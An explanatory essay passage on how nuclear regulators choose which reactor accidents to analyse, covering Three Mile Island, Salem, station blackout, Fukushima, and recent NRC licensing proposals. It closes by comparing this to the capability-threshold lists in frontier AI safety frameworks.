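Small breaks in the cooling circuit were on the list. Applicants had calculated that the emergency pumps would keep the core covered, but they had assumed that nobody would turn the pumps down.

On March 28, 1979, Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania was running near full power when its main feedwater pumps stopped. This was an anticipated operational occurrence, and at first the plant responded as designed. Pressure rose, a relief valve opened and the control rods dropped.

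| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Main feedwater stops and the turbine trips |
| 8 s | The control rods drop |
| 13 s | The relief valve should close but sticks open |
| 2 min | The emergency pumps start automatically |
| 4.5 min | Operators cut back the emergency flow |
| 8 min | An operator finds the auxiliary feedwater valves shut and opens them |
| 73–100 min | Operators stop the coolant pumps, which are vibrating |
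| 2 h 22 min | Operators close a backup valve, which stops the leak |

A light on the control panel went out when the relief valve received its signal to close, and the operators wrongly concluded that it had closed. They also saw the water level rising in the pressurizer, the tank on which the valve sits. The circuit as a whole was losing water, but steam forming elsewhere was pushing water into the tank. The operators had been trained not to let the pressurizer fill up, and no instrument measured the water level in the core. So they turned down pumps that were working correctly, and about half the core melted.

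The President's commission concluded that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. The equipment was therefore adequate for the leak. The single-failure criterion had required designers to consider the failure of one pump, but not the possibility that trained operators would turn down all the pumps for a reason that seemed sound.

The commission also criticized the industry's concentration on large breaks. Large breaks happen so fast that equipment must respond automatically, whereas a small leak unfolds over hours, during which people can help or do harm. The large break was a reasonable bounding case for sizing the pumps, but it did not cover the decisions operators might make.

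There had been a warning in September 1977, when the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and operators there also cut back the emergency flow. That reactor was at only 9% power, and the operators found the leak after about 20 minutes. Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox, which built both reactors, urged clearer instructions for operators, but none reached Three Mile Island before the accident. The NRC had published the Reactor Safety Study, the first large PRA of US reactors, in 1975. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* credits it with identifying key weaknesses that led to the accident.

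Afterwards the NRC required a direct indication of whether relief valves were open, better training and an engineer to advise each shift. Plants also rewrote their emergency procedures. Operators previously had to identify the accident before they could choose the right instructions. The new procedures start from symptoms, such as falling pressure, so they can also help in an accident that nobody has listed.

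Nearly half of the cladding reacted with steam, although the emergency cooling criteria allow only 1%. The reaction produced hydrogen, which burned inside the containment about ten hours into the accident. The NRC also later required many plants to control far more hydrogen than a design-basis LOCA would produce.

### The breakers at Salem

For most disturbances, analysts assumed that the control rods would drop when the protection system signaled them to. A disturbance in which the rods fail to drop is called an anticipated transient without scram (ATWS), where "scram" means a rapid shutdown. In a typical pressurized-water reactor, two breakers in series supply the current that holds the rods up. Opening either one drops the rods, so the design meets the single-failure criterion.

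The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards told the Atomic Energy Commission in December 1967 that the design of the protection system was unsatisfactory, according to *When Never Isn't Quite Long Enough* (Lochbaum, 2015). E. P. Epler, a consultant to the committee, warned in 1969 that a common-cause failure could prevent a scram. The reactor vendors believed there was no problem.

The two sides then argued for a decade about the probability that a reactor would fail to scram, which nobody could measure. NRC's *Regulatory Effectiveness of the Anticipated Transient Without Scram Rule* (2003) reports that estimates in 1978 ranged from 3 to 110 failures per million demands. The estimate depended partly on whether analysts counted naval reactors and which failures they included. At ten disturbances a year, the low estimate implies one failure to scram in about 33,000 reactor-years, and the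 high one implies one in about 900. *Anticipated Transient Without Scram* (Lochbaum, 2018) describes a 1977 article in an industry journal that called the issue a "nonproblem" and suggested leaving known scram failures out of the statistics.

In June 1980, operators at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama tried to shut down Unit 3, but 76 of its 185 control rods did not go all the way in. It took four scram signals and nearly 15 minutes to insert them all. Each rod had its own hydraulic piston, but half the pistons drained into the same pipework, which was probably already partly full of water.

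On February 22, 1983, the water level fell too low in a steam generator at Unit 1 of the Salem plant in New Jersey. The protection system signaled a scram, but both breakers stayed closed. An operator shut the reactor down by hand about three seconds later, so nobody noticed that the automatic shutdown had failed, and the plant restarted. On February 25 both breakers failed again. This time the manual shutdown came after 25 seconds, and investigators discovered the earlier failure. *Anticipated transient without scram events at Salem* calls this the first time a US commercial reactor failed to scram automatically on a valid signal.

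Both breakers failed for the same reason. Each had a device that should have released a latch when its voltage dropped, but the latches were binding. Lochbaum blames poor maintenance, including lubricant that had turned into something like glue. Pressing the manual switch also energized a second device in each breaker, the shunt trip, which worked. Each breaker therefore had two different ways to open, but the automatic signal used only one.

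NRC's *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012* put the chance of core damage at about one in 430 for each event. It assumed that operators would fail to shut the reactor down by hand one time in ten. Its model was meant for higher power than the 20% and 12% at which Salem was running, so the estimate may be too high for these events. At full power, the operators would have had little time to act. Pressure in a Westinghouse reactor like Salem's would pass the limit used in the analysis about 100 seconds after a failed scram, and in a Combustion Engineering reactor after 47 seconds.

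By then the NRC had proposed three versions of an ATWS rule. It received 39 comments, 31 of them from utilities, and the most common view was that no rule was needed. After Salem, *Amendments to 10 CFR 50 Related to Anticipated Transients Without Scram (ATWS)* (Minogue, 1983) presented the staff's case for a rule, which was that the existing system might cope with independent failures but was vulnerable to common-cause ones. The staff estimated that the rule would cost the industry about $525 million.

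The Commission adopted the rule in June 1984 as section 50.62 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Requirements for reduction of risk from anticipated transients without scram (ATWS) events*. The rule requires every pressurized-water reactor to have separate, diverse equipment that starts auxiliary feedwater and trips the turbine if a scram fails. Boiling-water reactors need a second way to trigger the control rods, equipment to stop the recirculation pumps and a system for injecting boron.

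The rule also requires a second scram system in reactors built by Combustion Engineering or Babcock & Wilcox. It does not require one in Westinghouse reactors, although the staff had wanted to include them and the failure that hastened the rule happened in one, at Salem. Westinghouse plants generally have more relief capacity, so they tolerate a failed scram better, and Salem's automatic signal now energizes the shunt trip as well.

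Twenty years later the NRC judged the rule effective. Lochbaum argues that it came too late to matter, because better maintenance and fewer disturbances had already reduced the risk. The NRC's own figures partly support him. Automatic scrams fell from about four per reactor-year in 1983 to 0.5 after 1997, which alone cut the expected frequency of ATWS almost tenfold. The decline doesn't show that the added equipment was useless, since no complete failure of the protection system had tested it. The NRC also reported a problem the rule's drafters had not considered. Longer use had bent some fuel assemblies, and control rods had gone in slowly or incompletely.

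### Losing all alternating current

A station blackout, in which the grid and the diesel generators both fail, was outside the design basis, even though a shared cause can make it more likely than some of the accidents inside it. The NRC's rule on blackout was prompted by a risk calculation rather than by damage to a reactor. NRC's *Item 44 Station Blackout Former USI* traces the concern to the 1975 Reactor Safety Study, which found that blackout could be an important part of the total risk at one of the two plants it examined. Poor experience with diesel generators added to the concern. The NRC listed blackout as an unresolved safety issue in 1979 and issued the rule, section 50.63, in June 1988. The industry had argued that its grids and generators were reliable enough, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Dark and Dangerous* notes that only 11 of 78 operating reactors had formal reliability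 programs for their emergency diesels before the rule.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Loss of all alternating current power*, each plant must withstand a blackout for a specified time and recover from it. The time depends on how many on-site generators the plant has, how reliable they are, how often the grid fails and how long it probably takes to restore. For most plants, it came to four or eight hours. The owner must show that batteries, steam-driven pumps and other equipment can cool the core for that long. An owner can skip this analysis if an alternative power source can supply the shutdown equipment within ten minutes.

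In March 1990, a truck at the Vogtle plant in Georgia hit a support for a power line and cut the supply to Unit 1, which was shut down for refueling. One diesel generator was out for maintenance. The other started but kept shutting itself down, as it is designed to do in normal mode to avoid damage. The operators restored cooling by switching the generator to emergency mode, which bypasses these protective shutdowns. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Disaster by Design* reports that the cooling water had reached about 136°F by then.

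The 1988 rule extended the analysis from one failure to several, but it assumed that power would return within hours and that a blackout would affect only one reactor at a site.

### A wave at Fukushima

In the 1960s, designers of the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan allowed for a tsunami of 3.1 meters, based on a wave that had crossed the Pacific from Chile. The owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company, raised the design height to 5.7 meters in 2002. In 2008 its engineers calculated that a large offshore earthquake could produce a wave of up to 15.7 meters. The company treated this as a trial calculation that needed further study and did not build defenses against a wave of that size. On March 11, 2011, the water reached about 14 to 15 meters at Units 1 to 4, where the ground was 10 meters above sea level.

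The NRC's *Station Blackout Mitigation Strategies* (2013) describes how the safety systems at Fukushima Daiichi responded. The magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut the grid connection. The three running reactors shut down, and emergency diesel generators started at all six units. About 40 minutes later the first large tsunami wave arrived. Units 1 to 5 lost all alternating current, and Units 1 and 2 soon lost their batteries as well. Operators lost the ability to cool Unit 1 after several hours, Unit 3 after about 36 hours and Unit 2 after about 70 hours. The fuel in all three was damaged.

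More generators of the same kind would not have helped, because the wave flooded generators, switchgear, batteries and seawater pumps at once. Two air-cooled diesel generators serving Units 2 and 4 survived, but they could not supply power because the switchgear connecting them to the plant was under water. Engineers call this a cliff edge, where a small rise in the hazard beyond some level disables nearly everything. An analyst who considers hazards only up to the design value may miss it.

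An NRC task force responded in July 2011 by recommending that every plant be able to withstand a blackout for at least eight hours with its installed equipment, and for 72 hours with further preparations while outside help was on its way. It also recommended putting this equipment in watertight enclosures or one level (about 5 to 6 meters) above the design flood.

In March 2012 the NRC ordered plants to prepare a three-stage response. Operators first use installed equipment, then portable pumps and generators kept at the site, and finally equipment from elsewhere. They must be able to do this at every reactor on the site and must assume that alternating-current power does not return. The industry calls this approach FLEX. The Commission found the order necessary for adequate protection. Nourbakhsh notes in *Dealing with Beyond-Design-Basis Accidents in Nuclear Safety Decisions* that the NRC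 does not consider costs when it sets requirements on that basis.

FLEX planners assume that a site has lost alternating current or its normal supply of cooling water, and they do not need to know which event caused the loss. This partly avoids the problem of an incomplete list of accidents. A portable pump can replace one that has flooded or burned, if people can reach it and connect it in time.

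In 2019 the NRC made the main requirements permanent in section 50.155. Its staff had wanted owners to protect the portable equipment against newly recalculated floods and earthquakes, but the commissioners voted three to two to remove that requirement. The rule requires reasonable protection only against natural events up to the size assumed in the plant's original design basis. Many owners had already assessed their plans against the newer estimates, but at a plant that met only the minimum requirement, a flood that exceeded an outdated design value could disable both the installed pumps and their portable replacements.

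### One rule at a time

The task force judged a similar accident unlikely in the United States and saw no imminent risk in letting plants keep operating. But it called the NRC's requirements for events beyond the design basis a "patchwork". The agency had added them one at a time, and plant owners and inspectors treated some with more care than others. Some measures, such as the guidelines for managing a melted core, were voluntary.

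The task force's first recommendation was to replace the patchwork with a "logical, systematic, and coherent regulatory framework" that would have balanced defense in depth against risk and included explicit requirements for beyond-design-basis events. Nourbakhsh explains that a second task force, led by Commissioner George Apostolakis, proposed something similar, called a design-enhancement category.

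Nourbakhsh suggested a possible test for such a category. Regulators had often interpreted a "credible" event as one more frequent than once in a million years. Under a test based on that threshold, a plant would have to keep doses within the existing siting limit for any accident whose release was more frequent than that, even if the accident involved several failures.

NRC staff proposed a new category for these events in 2013, but the Commission rejected it in May 2014 and closed the recommendation. In 2016 the Commission approved the staff's advice to keep the existing framework. Owners must still meet separate rules for different events, although the NRC's 2026 proposal would at least define "beyond design basis event".

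Other regulators did create a category. In 2012 the IAEA introduced design extension conditions, accidents more severe than design-basis accidents that the designer must nevertheless consider. The Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association, a group of national regulators, wrote a version for existing reactors in 2014. It divides the conditions into two groups:

- In group A, the plant must prevent severe fuel damage. Typical examples are a station blackout and a failure to scram.
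- In group B, the fuel has already suffered severe damage, and the plant must limit the release.

Analysts may use realistic assumptions for these conditions and need not add a single failure, much as under the American rules for blackout and ATWS. The main difference is that the European approach requires the designer to search for such conditions systematically, using deterministic analysis, PRA and engineering judgment, instead of waiting for the regulator to write a rule about each one.

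The search still produces a list, and someone must decide where to stop. The IAEA also asks designers to "practically eliminate" accidents that would cause large or early releases. Designers can show either that such an accident is physically impossible or, with high confidence, that it is extremely unlikely. The second option brings back the question of which accidents are credible, and the sudden rupture of a reactor vessel is again a standard example.

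### Do the accidents refute the method?

In each of these cases, someone had identified the danger in advance, so the case against the method does not depend on expecting engineers to foresee everything. Epler warned about common-cause failures 14 years before Salem, the Reactor Safety Study identified blackout as a risk 13 years before the rule, and Davis-Besse had nearly the same accident 18 months before Three Mile Island. The 2008 calculation of the tsunami height at Fukushima was within about two meters of the actual wave.

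These warnings look clearer in hindsight than they were at the time, because engineers also raise many concerns that never lead to accidents. But the delays suggest a weakness in how the list changed. An applicant has to prove that its plant survives a listed accident, whereas the regulator had to justify any new requirement to cover an unlisted one, and the industry could delay that requirement by disputing a probability that nobody could measure.

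Equipment built for listed accidents also worked in unlisted ones, which supports the method. The containment at Three Mile Island was designed to withstand the steam from a large pipe break. During the accident, burning hydrogen raised the pressure inside to about 28 pounds per square inch, less than half the design value, and the building held. People living nearby received an average dose of only about 1 millirem. The operators eventually covered the core with water again, using the emergency pumps they had turned down earlier. At Fukushima, a steam-driven pump cooled Unit 2 for almost three days, far longer than its designers had planned.

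That pump only delayed the damage, and the Fukushima containments leaked. More than 100,000 people had to leave their homes. The comparison suggests that such equipment helps in an unlisted accident if the accident requires a function the plant already has and leaves the equipment able to work. Both conditions were met at Three Mile Island. The Fukushima plant needed cooling and electric power, which it was designed to provide, but the tsunami had destroyed most of the equipment for providing them.

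The accidents show that the list was incomplete, and the Atomic Energy Commission had said as early as 1962 that it did not claim otherwise. They do not show that preparing for listed accidents is useless, or that redundancy alone would have been enough. At Fukushima, one of Unit 6's emergency diesel generators kept running because it was air-cooled, stood on higher ground than those at Units 1 to 4 and still had working switchgear. Operators used it to power Units 5 and 6, and the fuel in those two reactors did not melt.

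## Can event frequencies or one worst-case accident replace the list?

Regulators wrote the traditional list of accidents for large reactors cooled by ordinary water. Companies now want to license reactors cooled by helium, molten salt or liquid metal, and much of the list does not apply to them. The NRC has been developing ways to license a reactor without the list. One way is to estimate how often each accident would happen and use that frequency to set how strictly the designer must analyze it. For a small reactor, the designer can instead assume one very bad release of radioactivity and show that people nearby would be safe, whatever caused the release.

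### Sorting whole sequences

The most developed frequency method is NEI 18-04, which the Nuclear Energy Institute published in August 2019. It is the industry method that Doane described that year as an extension of the third alternative to the single-failure criterion. The NRC endorsed it in 2020 as one acceptable method for reactors not cooled by ordinary water.

The designer starts with a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) of the plant and groups similar event sequences into families. A sequence is an initiating event together with everything that then works or fails. The grouping prevents a designer from excluding an accident by splitting it into many rarer versions.

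| Class in NEI 18-04 | Frequency per plant-year | Dose target at the rare end of the class |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipated operational occurrence | 1 in 100 or more | 1 rem |
| Design-basis event | 1 in 100 down to 1 in 10,000 | 25 rem |
| Beyond-design-basis event | 1 in 10,000 down to 5 in 10 million | 750 rem |

The doses are for a person at the edge of the exclusion area. A rarer sequence is allowed a higher dose, but the dose target rises more slowly than the frequency falls. Multiplying the frequency by the dose target gives 0.01 rem per year at the first boundary, 0.0025 at the second and about 0.0004 at the last, so a rare accident has to carry less risk than a common one. Separate targets apply to the total risk from all the sequences.

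The two-train plant from the earlier common-cause example shows how the sorting works. On average, it loses its grid connection three times in 100 years and has a large pipe break five times in a million years. In 5% of train failures, the cause disables both trains.

| Sequence | Frequency per year | Class in NEI 18-04 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of the grid, both trains work | 1 in 34 | Anticipated operational occurrence |
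| Loss of the grid, one train fails | 1 in 1,800 | Design-basis event |
| Loss of the grid, both trains fail | 1 in 56,000 | Beyond-design-basis event |
| Large pipe break, both trains work | 1 in 200,000 | Beyond-design-basis event |
| Large pipe break, one train fails | 1 in 11 million | Below the cut-off |

The designer has to analyze the loss of the grid with both trains failed, which the single-failure criterion leaves out. The pipe break with one failed train, which the criterion requires, is too infrequent to be included. If the uncertainty in a sequence's frequency extends across a boundary, the designer checks the sequence against the targets on both sides.

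NEI 18-04 still has design-basis accidents, but the designer derives them instead of taking them from a list:

1. For each design-basis event, the designer works out which safety functions must succeed to keep the dose within the target.
2. The designer finds all the equipment that could perform each function and chooses some of it to be safety-related.
3. The designer then repeats the event on the assumption that only the safety-related equipment responds. This is the design-basis accident, and a conservative calculation must keep its dose within 25 rem.

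The designer does not have to assume a single failure, because the PRA already includes sequences with one, two or more failures. Reliability targets replace that assumption. Suppose losing both trains after a grid failure would give a dose above 25 rem. That sequence must stay rarer than 1 in 10,000 per year, so cooling may fail on at most 0.0001 / 0.03 of demands, or about one in 300. A single train that fails one time in 100 misses this target, but the pair meets it by failing on only 0.00059 of demands. The designer ends up with a second train, as under the single-failure criterion, but could also have met the target with one much more reliable train. The designer also has to show that safety does not depend entirely on any one feature, however reliable it appears in the PRA.

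### Starting with a blank sheet

Part 53 of the NRC's regulations, finalized in March 2026, uses similar reasoning for reactors of any type. According to the NRC guide *Technology-Inclusive Identification of Licensing Events for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), the events an applicant analyzes must together cover suitable combinations of equipment failures, human errors, and hazards inside and outside the plant. They must range from anticipated operational occurrences to very unlikely sequences, and include at least one design-basis accident. Applicants must therefore consider human error from the start of the search, which was not the practice before Three Mile Island.

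In the guide, the NRC advises designers to look for events without relying on predefined lists, "starting with a blank sheet of paper". The guide also covers the older licensing routes, but its advice is not binding under any of them.

Starting without a preset list of accidents suits a new type of reactor. In some molten-salt designs, for instance, the fuel is a liquid that circulates through pumps and pipes, so an analyst who started from a list of ways to overheat solid fuel rods would be considering the wrong accidents. But the old list also preserves what engineers learned from past accidents, and an analyst who starts without it has to rediscover those lessons. An applicant for a water-cooled reactor on one of the older licensing routes has some protection against overlooking them, because it must still compare its design with the Standard Review Plan. No comparable record exists for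 most of the new designs.

### Thresholds for initiating events

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which required the NRC to carry out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations. Under one section, he directed the agency to adopt thresholds, based on data where feasible, to focus safety assessments on "credible, realistic risks". The NRC published its proposal on July 16, 2026. It is 553 pages long (Patel, 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*).

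The proposal would add definitions of "design basis event" and "beyond design basis event" to section 50.2. The NRC explains that applicants have until now taken their design-basis events from Chapter 15 of the Standard Review Plan, which worked well for large water-cooled reactors but less well for other designs. The new definitions would be short, and a draft guide, DG-1454, would supply the numerical thresholds. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards sets out these thresholds in *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), a letter to the NRC's chairman.

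| Frequency of the initiating event per reactor-year | Class in DG-1454 | What the applicant must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 or more | Design-basis event | Use the traditional conservative analysis |
| 1 in 10,000 down to 1 in a million | Beyond-design-basis event | Use a realistic analysis, and check uncertainties and cliff edges |
| Below 1 in a million | Not credible | Nothing, unless another regulation requires it |

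For the middle class, the applicant would assume that all equipment works unless the initiating event disables it, according to slides the NRC presented in August 2026. The applicant would not assume an additional single failure and could count on equipment that is not safety-related, but it would have to show that the plant has enough defense in depth and safety margin.

DG-1454 and NEI 18-04 both use the terms "design-basis event" and "beyond-design-basis event", but define them by different frequencies. DG-1454 uses the frequency of the initiating event alone. The NRC chose this because an applicant can estimate it without a full PRA, which Part 50 does not otherwise require. The drawback is that later failures do not affect how an event is classified. In the two-train plant, loss of the grid is a design-basis event, so the applicant analyzes it conservatively with one failed train. The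 loss of both trains is outside that analysis, although it is far more frequent than the pipe break. The applicant has to consider it only because the NRC wrote a separate rule for station blackout in 1988.

The agency had first considered moving blackout and the failure to shut down into the design-basis class. It decided against this because experience had shown that plants could handle both adequately without the strictest equipment rules.

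The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards called the overall approach viable but warned that the conflicting terms could cause confusion, particularly because "design basis accident" would still have no definition in Part 50. It also suggested adding limits on consequences for each class, as NEI 18-04 does. Two initiating events that each happen once in 100,000 years may differ enormously in the harm they cause.

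### How much data is behind a threshold?

DG-1454 classifies events by the upper 95% confidence bound on their frequency, which is more cautious than using the best estimate. If an analyst's best estimate for an event is three in 100,000 per year but the true value could plausibly be ten times higher, the event counts as three in 10,000 per year and goes into the design-basis class. An applicant with poor data therefore faces a stricter analysis.

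Operating records alone will seldom be enough to move an event out of that class. If an event has never happened in n reactor-years, the upper 95% bound on its frequency is about 3/n, the same formula that limited the Planning Research Corporation in the 1960s. An analyst would need 30,000 reactor-years without the event to bring that bound down to one in 10,000 per reactor-year, and three million to bring it down to one in a million. All the world's power reactors together have run for about 20,000 reactor-years. To estimate frequencies this low, the analyst has to combine records with tests, models of how parts fail, and expert opinion. The estimates an applicant compares with the exact thresholds will therefore often depend on judgment.

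In July, Mike Franovich, a senior NRC official, told the advisory committee that the thresholds would screen out "extremely unlikely initiators" (transcript, NRC's *737th Meeting Advisory Committee On Reactor Safeguards (ACRS)*, 2026). He also wanted staff and applicants to spend less time arguing about whether a new design needs an exemption from a rule written for an old one. This is a reasonable aim, given that in the NuScale dispute the commissioners had to decide whether one small valve could fail to close.

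The NRC acknowledges that the new definitions could remove some events from consideration altogether. The definitions would not remove events named in a regulation. Applicants would still have to calculate the doses from a large assumed release of fission products, which is what remains of the old maximum credible accident.

Section 50.46 requires the emergency cooling system to cope with breaks up to the largest pipe, whatever their frequency, and Criterion 35 requires it to do so despite a single failure. If frequency alone decided, the largest break would belong in the middle class, at the illustrative five in a million years, and the applicant could analyze it realistically with every pump working. In 2005 the NRC proposed relaxing the analysis for breaks above a certain size, but later abandoned the idea. The July proposal would change section 50.46 through its provisions on more highly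 enriched fuel, so the final wording of that section will matter more for the largest break than DG-1454 will.

The definitions would apply to applications submitted at least 180 days after the rule takes effect. Owners of existing plants could choose to adopt them.

### Letting the applicant propose the test

Other parts of the July proposal would let an applicant replace individual requirements, rather than change how events are sorted. A new section, 50.220, would let an applicant propose its own acceptance criteria in place of those in the regulations. An applicant now needs an exemption to do this and must show special circumstances to get one. The new section would remove that condition but set a higher safety standard. According to the NRC's August slides, the replacement would have to provide the same level of safety as the original criterion, whereas an exemption requires only that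 there be no undue risk.

The proposal would also let applicants depart from the general design criteria without an exemption if they justify it. Those criteria contain the requirements to survive a single failure, so an applicant could presumably argue that a reliability target, or a design with no pumps to fail, serves the same purpose as a spare train.

The NRC would change Criterion 28 more directly, by dropping a requirement and letting the applicant propose a different design-basis accident for its reactivity controls. The criterion now requires designers of water-cooled reactors to consider accidents in which a control rod drops out of the core, or is ejected from it unless the design positively prevents ejection. For other types of reactor, the general design criteria are only guidance. Rod ejection is a serious danger in a pressurized-water reactor, where high pressure could drive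 the rod out, but it may be impossible in a reactor that runs at low pressure.

A better-matched accident makes a better test. However, the applicant would choose the accident that its own design must survive, and the NRC would rely on its reviewers' knowledge of the design to catch a convenient choice. The agency's capacity for such reviews is under strain. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports unusually high staff losses at the agency and a White House budget plan to cut nearly 200 more full-time positions. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that those who had left were "the very senior, most experienced folks".

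The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards supported the alternatives, largely because applicants would still have to maintain defense in depth and safety margins. It was more cautious about the whole package and warned that the drive to remove prescriptive rules could accidentally introduce new vulnerabilities. The committee asked the staff to use the comment period to look for gaps and contradictions, given how much the NRC was changing and how fast.

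That period ended on August 31, and the NRC estimated that it would publish a final rule in December 2026. No final version seems to have appeared by late November, although the agency had finished other work under the executive order. In October it issued a rule that makes it easier for applicants to reuse safety evidence from military and Department of Energy demonstration reactors. FedScoop lists the Union of Concerned Scientists among the rule's skeptics. Some opponents feared that the rule would weaken independent civilian oversight, but the NRC replied that its own reviews and safety standards would not change. In November the agency published new hearing procedures with stricter deadlines, which National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* describes as the most significant changes to the agency's rules of practice since 2004.

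### An event with no frequency

Under both NEI 18-04 and DG-1454, an analyst must name an event before estimating its frequency. An event that nobody names adds nothing to the total, as if its frequency were zero. PRA specialists call this the completeness problem. Confidence bounds do not help, because they cover only uncertainty about the frequency of events already in the model. An analyst can raise a pump's failure rate and rerun the model, but cannot do this for a failure the model leaves out.

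The problem grows as the calculated risk falls. Suppose a PRA puts the frequency of a large release from a new reactor at one in a million per year. Suppose there is also a 1% chance that the search missed a type of accident that would cause such a release once in 1,000 years. The possible omission contributes

0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001,

or one in 100,000 per year, which is ten times the calculated total. To bring this contribution down to the calculated figure, the designer would need to be 99.9% sure that no such accident exists. Recalculating the known sequences more precisely would make almost no difference.

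A fixed list has the same gap, so this argument does not make a frequency method worse than a list. The frequency method is better in some ways, because known dangers stayed off the old list for years, and a designer who must analyze every sequence above a cut-off has less room to leave out a known combination of failures. It might not have helped at Fukushima, where an analyst would have used the owner's estimate of how often a large tsunami strikes. If that estimate was too low, a number rather than an opinion would have been the reason for excluding the tsunami, but it would still have been excluded.

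Defense in depth is the main protection against events that nobody has foreseen, because a containment or a spare source of water may help whatever the cause. NEI 18-04 requires a separate assessment of defense in depth, but the NRC's draft position in DG-1454 is that a plant complying with Part 50 inherently has enough.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards accepted this for large water-cooled reactors, for which the NRC wrote Part 50, but not for new designs. The rules on blackout and failed shutdowns came from experience with water-cooled reactors and reflect their weaknesses. A reactor with an unfamiliar coolant may have different weaknesses, and nobody has run enough of them to find out. The committee asked the staff to make clear when compliance is sufficient and to write guidance for the other cases. This is probably the most important criticism in its letter, because the designs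 that benefit most from dropping the old list are also the most likely to have an incomplete new one.

The same weakness affects changes at licensed plants. Under the July proposal, an owner could use a PRA to justify some changes without asking the NRC first. The change would have to add less than five in 10 million per year to the core damage frequency and less than a tenth of that to the frequency of large early releases. The owner would also have to maintain defense in depth and safety margins. The committee noted that the draft guidance covers the frequencies in detail but has little on how to judge the other two conditions. NRC staff currently check that judgment when they review a risk-based request. The committee recommended that the staff audit early cases in which owners approve their own changes.

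### Assuming the worst release

The alternative is to limit the consequences of an accident without asking what could cause it. Safety analyses for university research reactors have long done this by using a maximum hypothetical accident, a release that is assumed without explanation. Unlike the maximum credible accident of the 1950s, it does not have to be credible. For a common type of university reactor, analysts assume that one fuel element loses its cladding in open air. For most university research reactors, a rule that the NRC issued in December 2024 sets an accident dose limit of 1 rem.

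The NRC now wants to extend parts of this approach to commercial plants. Its *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026), published on May 1, proposes a new Part 57 for reactors that produce between a few kilowatts and several tens of megawatts. A developer could build many identical units, and the agency hopes to issue an operating license within 6 to 12 months of accepting an application. Applicants could propose their own definition of "safety-related". To meet the entry criteria for these rules, according to *NRC Part 57* by the blogger genathekernel, a developer would have to show that even the worst credible release stays below a limit on the dose outside the site. The executive order required a final version by November 23, 2026, but none seems to have appeared by then.

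Small size helps in two ways. A core that produces 10 MW of heat contains about 1/340 as much radioactive iodine as the 3,400 MW core in the earlier example, because iodine content is roughly proportional to power. Its decay heat is also about 1/340 as large, and an hour after shutdown it is around 100 kilowatts. A suitable design can lose that much heat through its walls to the surrounding air or ground, so the fuel may stay intact even if every pump fails. A limit on how much fuel a reactor may hold has a similar purpose, since no accident can release more than the core contains.

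Even so, a small core does not guarantee a small dose. In the 1962 worked example, one part in 48,000 of a large core's iodine escaped from the containment in the first two hours. Suppose this gave a dose of exactly 25 rem at the edge of the site, and that the dose is proportional to the iodine released. To stay within 1 rem at the same distance, the 10 MW reactor could release at most

(1/48,000) × (3,400/10) × (1/25) ≈ 1/3,500

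of its own iodine. Something must hold back the rest, and on a smaller site, where the public is closer, it would have to hold back even more. Many developers rely on the fuel itself, which consists of tiny particles that each have several layers of protective coating. If the coatings stay below the temperature at which they start to fail, the cause of the accident hardly matters.

This makes a worst-case release less vulnerable to an incomplete list than any method that depends on frequencies. It covers an unforeseen leak, fire or operator error, provided that the event cannot release more than the analyst assumed. The designer does not have to list every cause, but must know every physical process that could damage the fuel. There are fewer such processes than causes, though the designer can still overlook one.

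The advisory committee found a possible omission of this kind in the July proposal, which uses a similar calculation to decide how thoroughly an applicant must study its site. The applicant calculates the dose after a severe natural event has caused widespread equipment failure, assuming that only the physical and chemical properties of the radioactive material limit the release. If the dose at the edge of the exclusion area is below 25 rem, the reactor qualifies for the more flexible rules.

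The draft guidance explains how to account for the temperature the fuel would reach without cooling, but the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards found it less clear about a runaway chain reaction. In some microreactors, a power surge without a shutdown could release energy violently and do much more harm than a loss of cooling. For such a reactor, an analyst who considered only the loss of cooling would misidentify the worst accident.

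Large plants cannot use this approach alone. In the same example, a 3,400 MW reactor would have to hold back all but about one part in 1.2 million of its iodine, even if its core melted, to keep the dose within 1 rem. In the 1960s, regulators stopped relying on containment buildings to do that.

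## Do AI developers and regulators already work from a list of hazards?

They do, but the lists are short. The most capable general-purpose AI models run chatbots and AI agents, and people can use the same model to write a letter, a computer program or an attack on a computer network. The developers of these models, and the governments that have begun to regulate them, mostly name a handful of catastrophes, such as a biological attack or a large cyberattack. Most entries on the lists describe an ability that would make a catastrophe more likely, and few describe an event such as a coolant pipe breaking.

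### The lists companies wrote for themselves

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first list of this kind in September 2023 as part of its Responsible Scaling Policy. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares 12 such frameworks. The first common element it lists is the capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model would pose severe risk and its developer would need new safeguards.

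OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), from the company behind ChatGPT, tracks three abilities and sets two thresholds for each.

| Ability | "High" threshold | "Critical" threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat | Helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help |
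| Self-improvement | Helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a skilled mid-career engineer would | Matches a superhuman researcher, or makes progress five times as fast as in 2024 for several months |

OpenAI requires a model that reaches its High level to have adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical to have them during development too. It tracks an ability only if it could plausibly cause severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The ability must also be measurable, and the harm must be new and either sudden or irreversible. This test limits which hazards are considered, roughly as the word "credible" did for reactor accidents in 1962.

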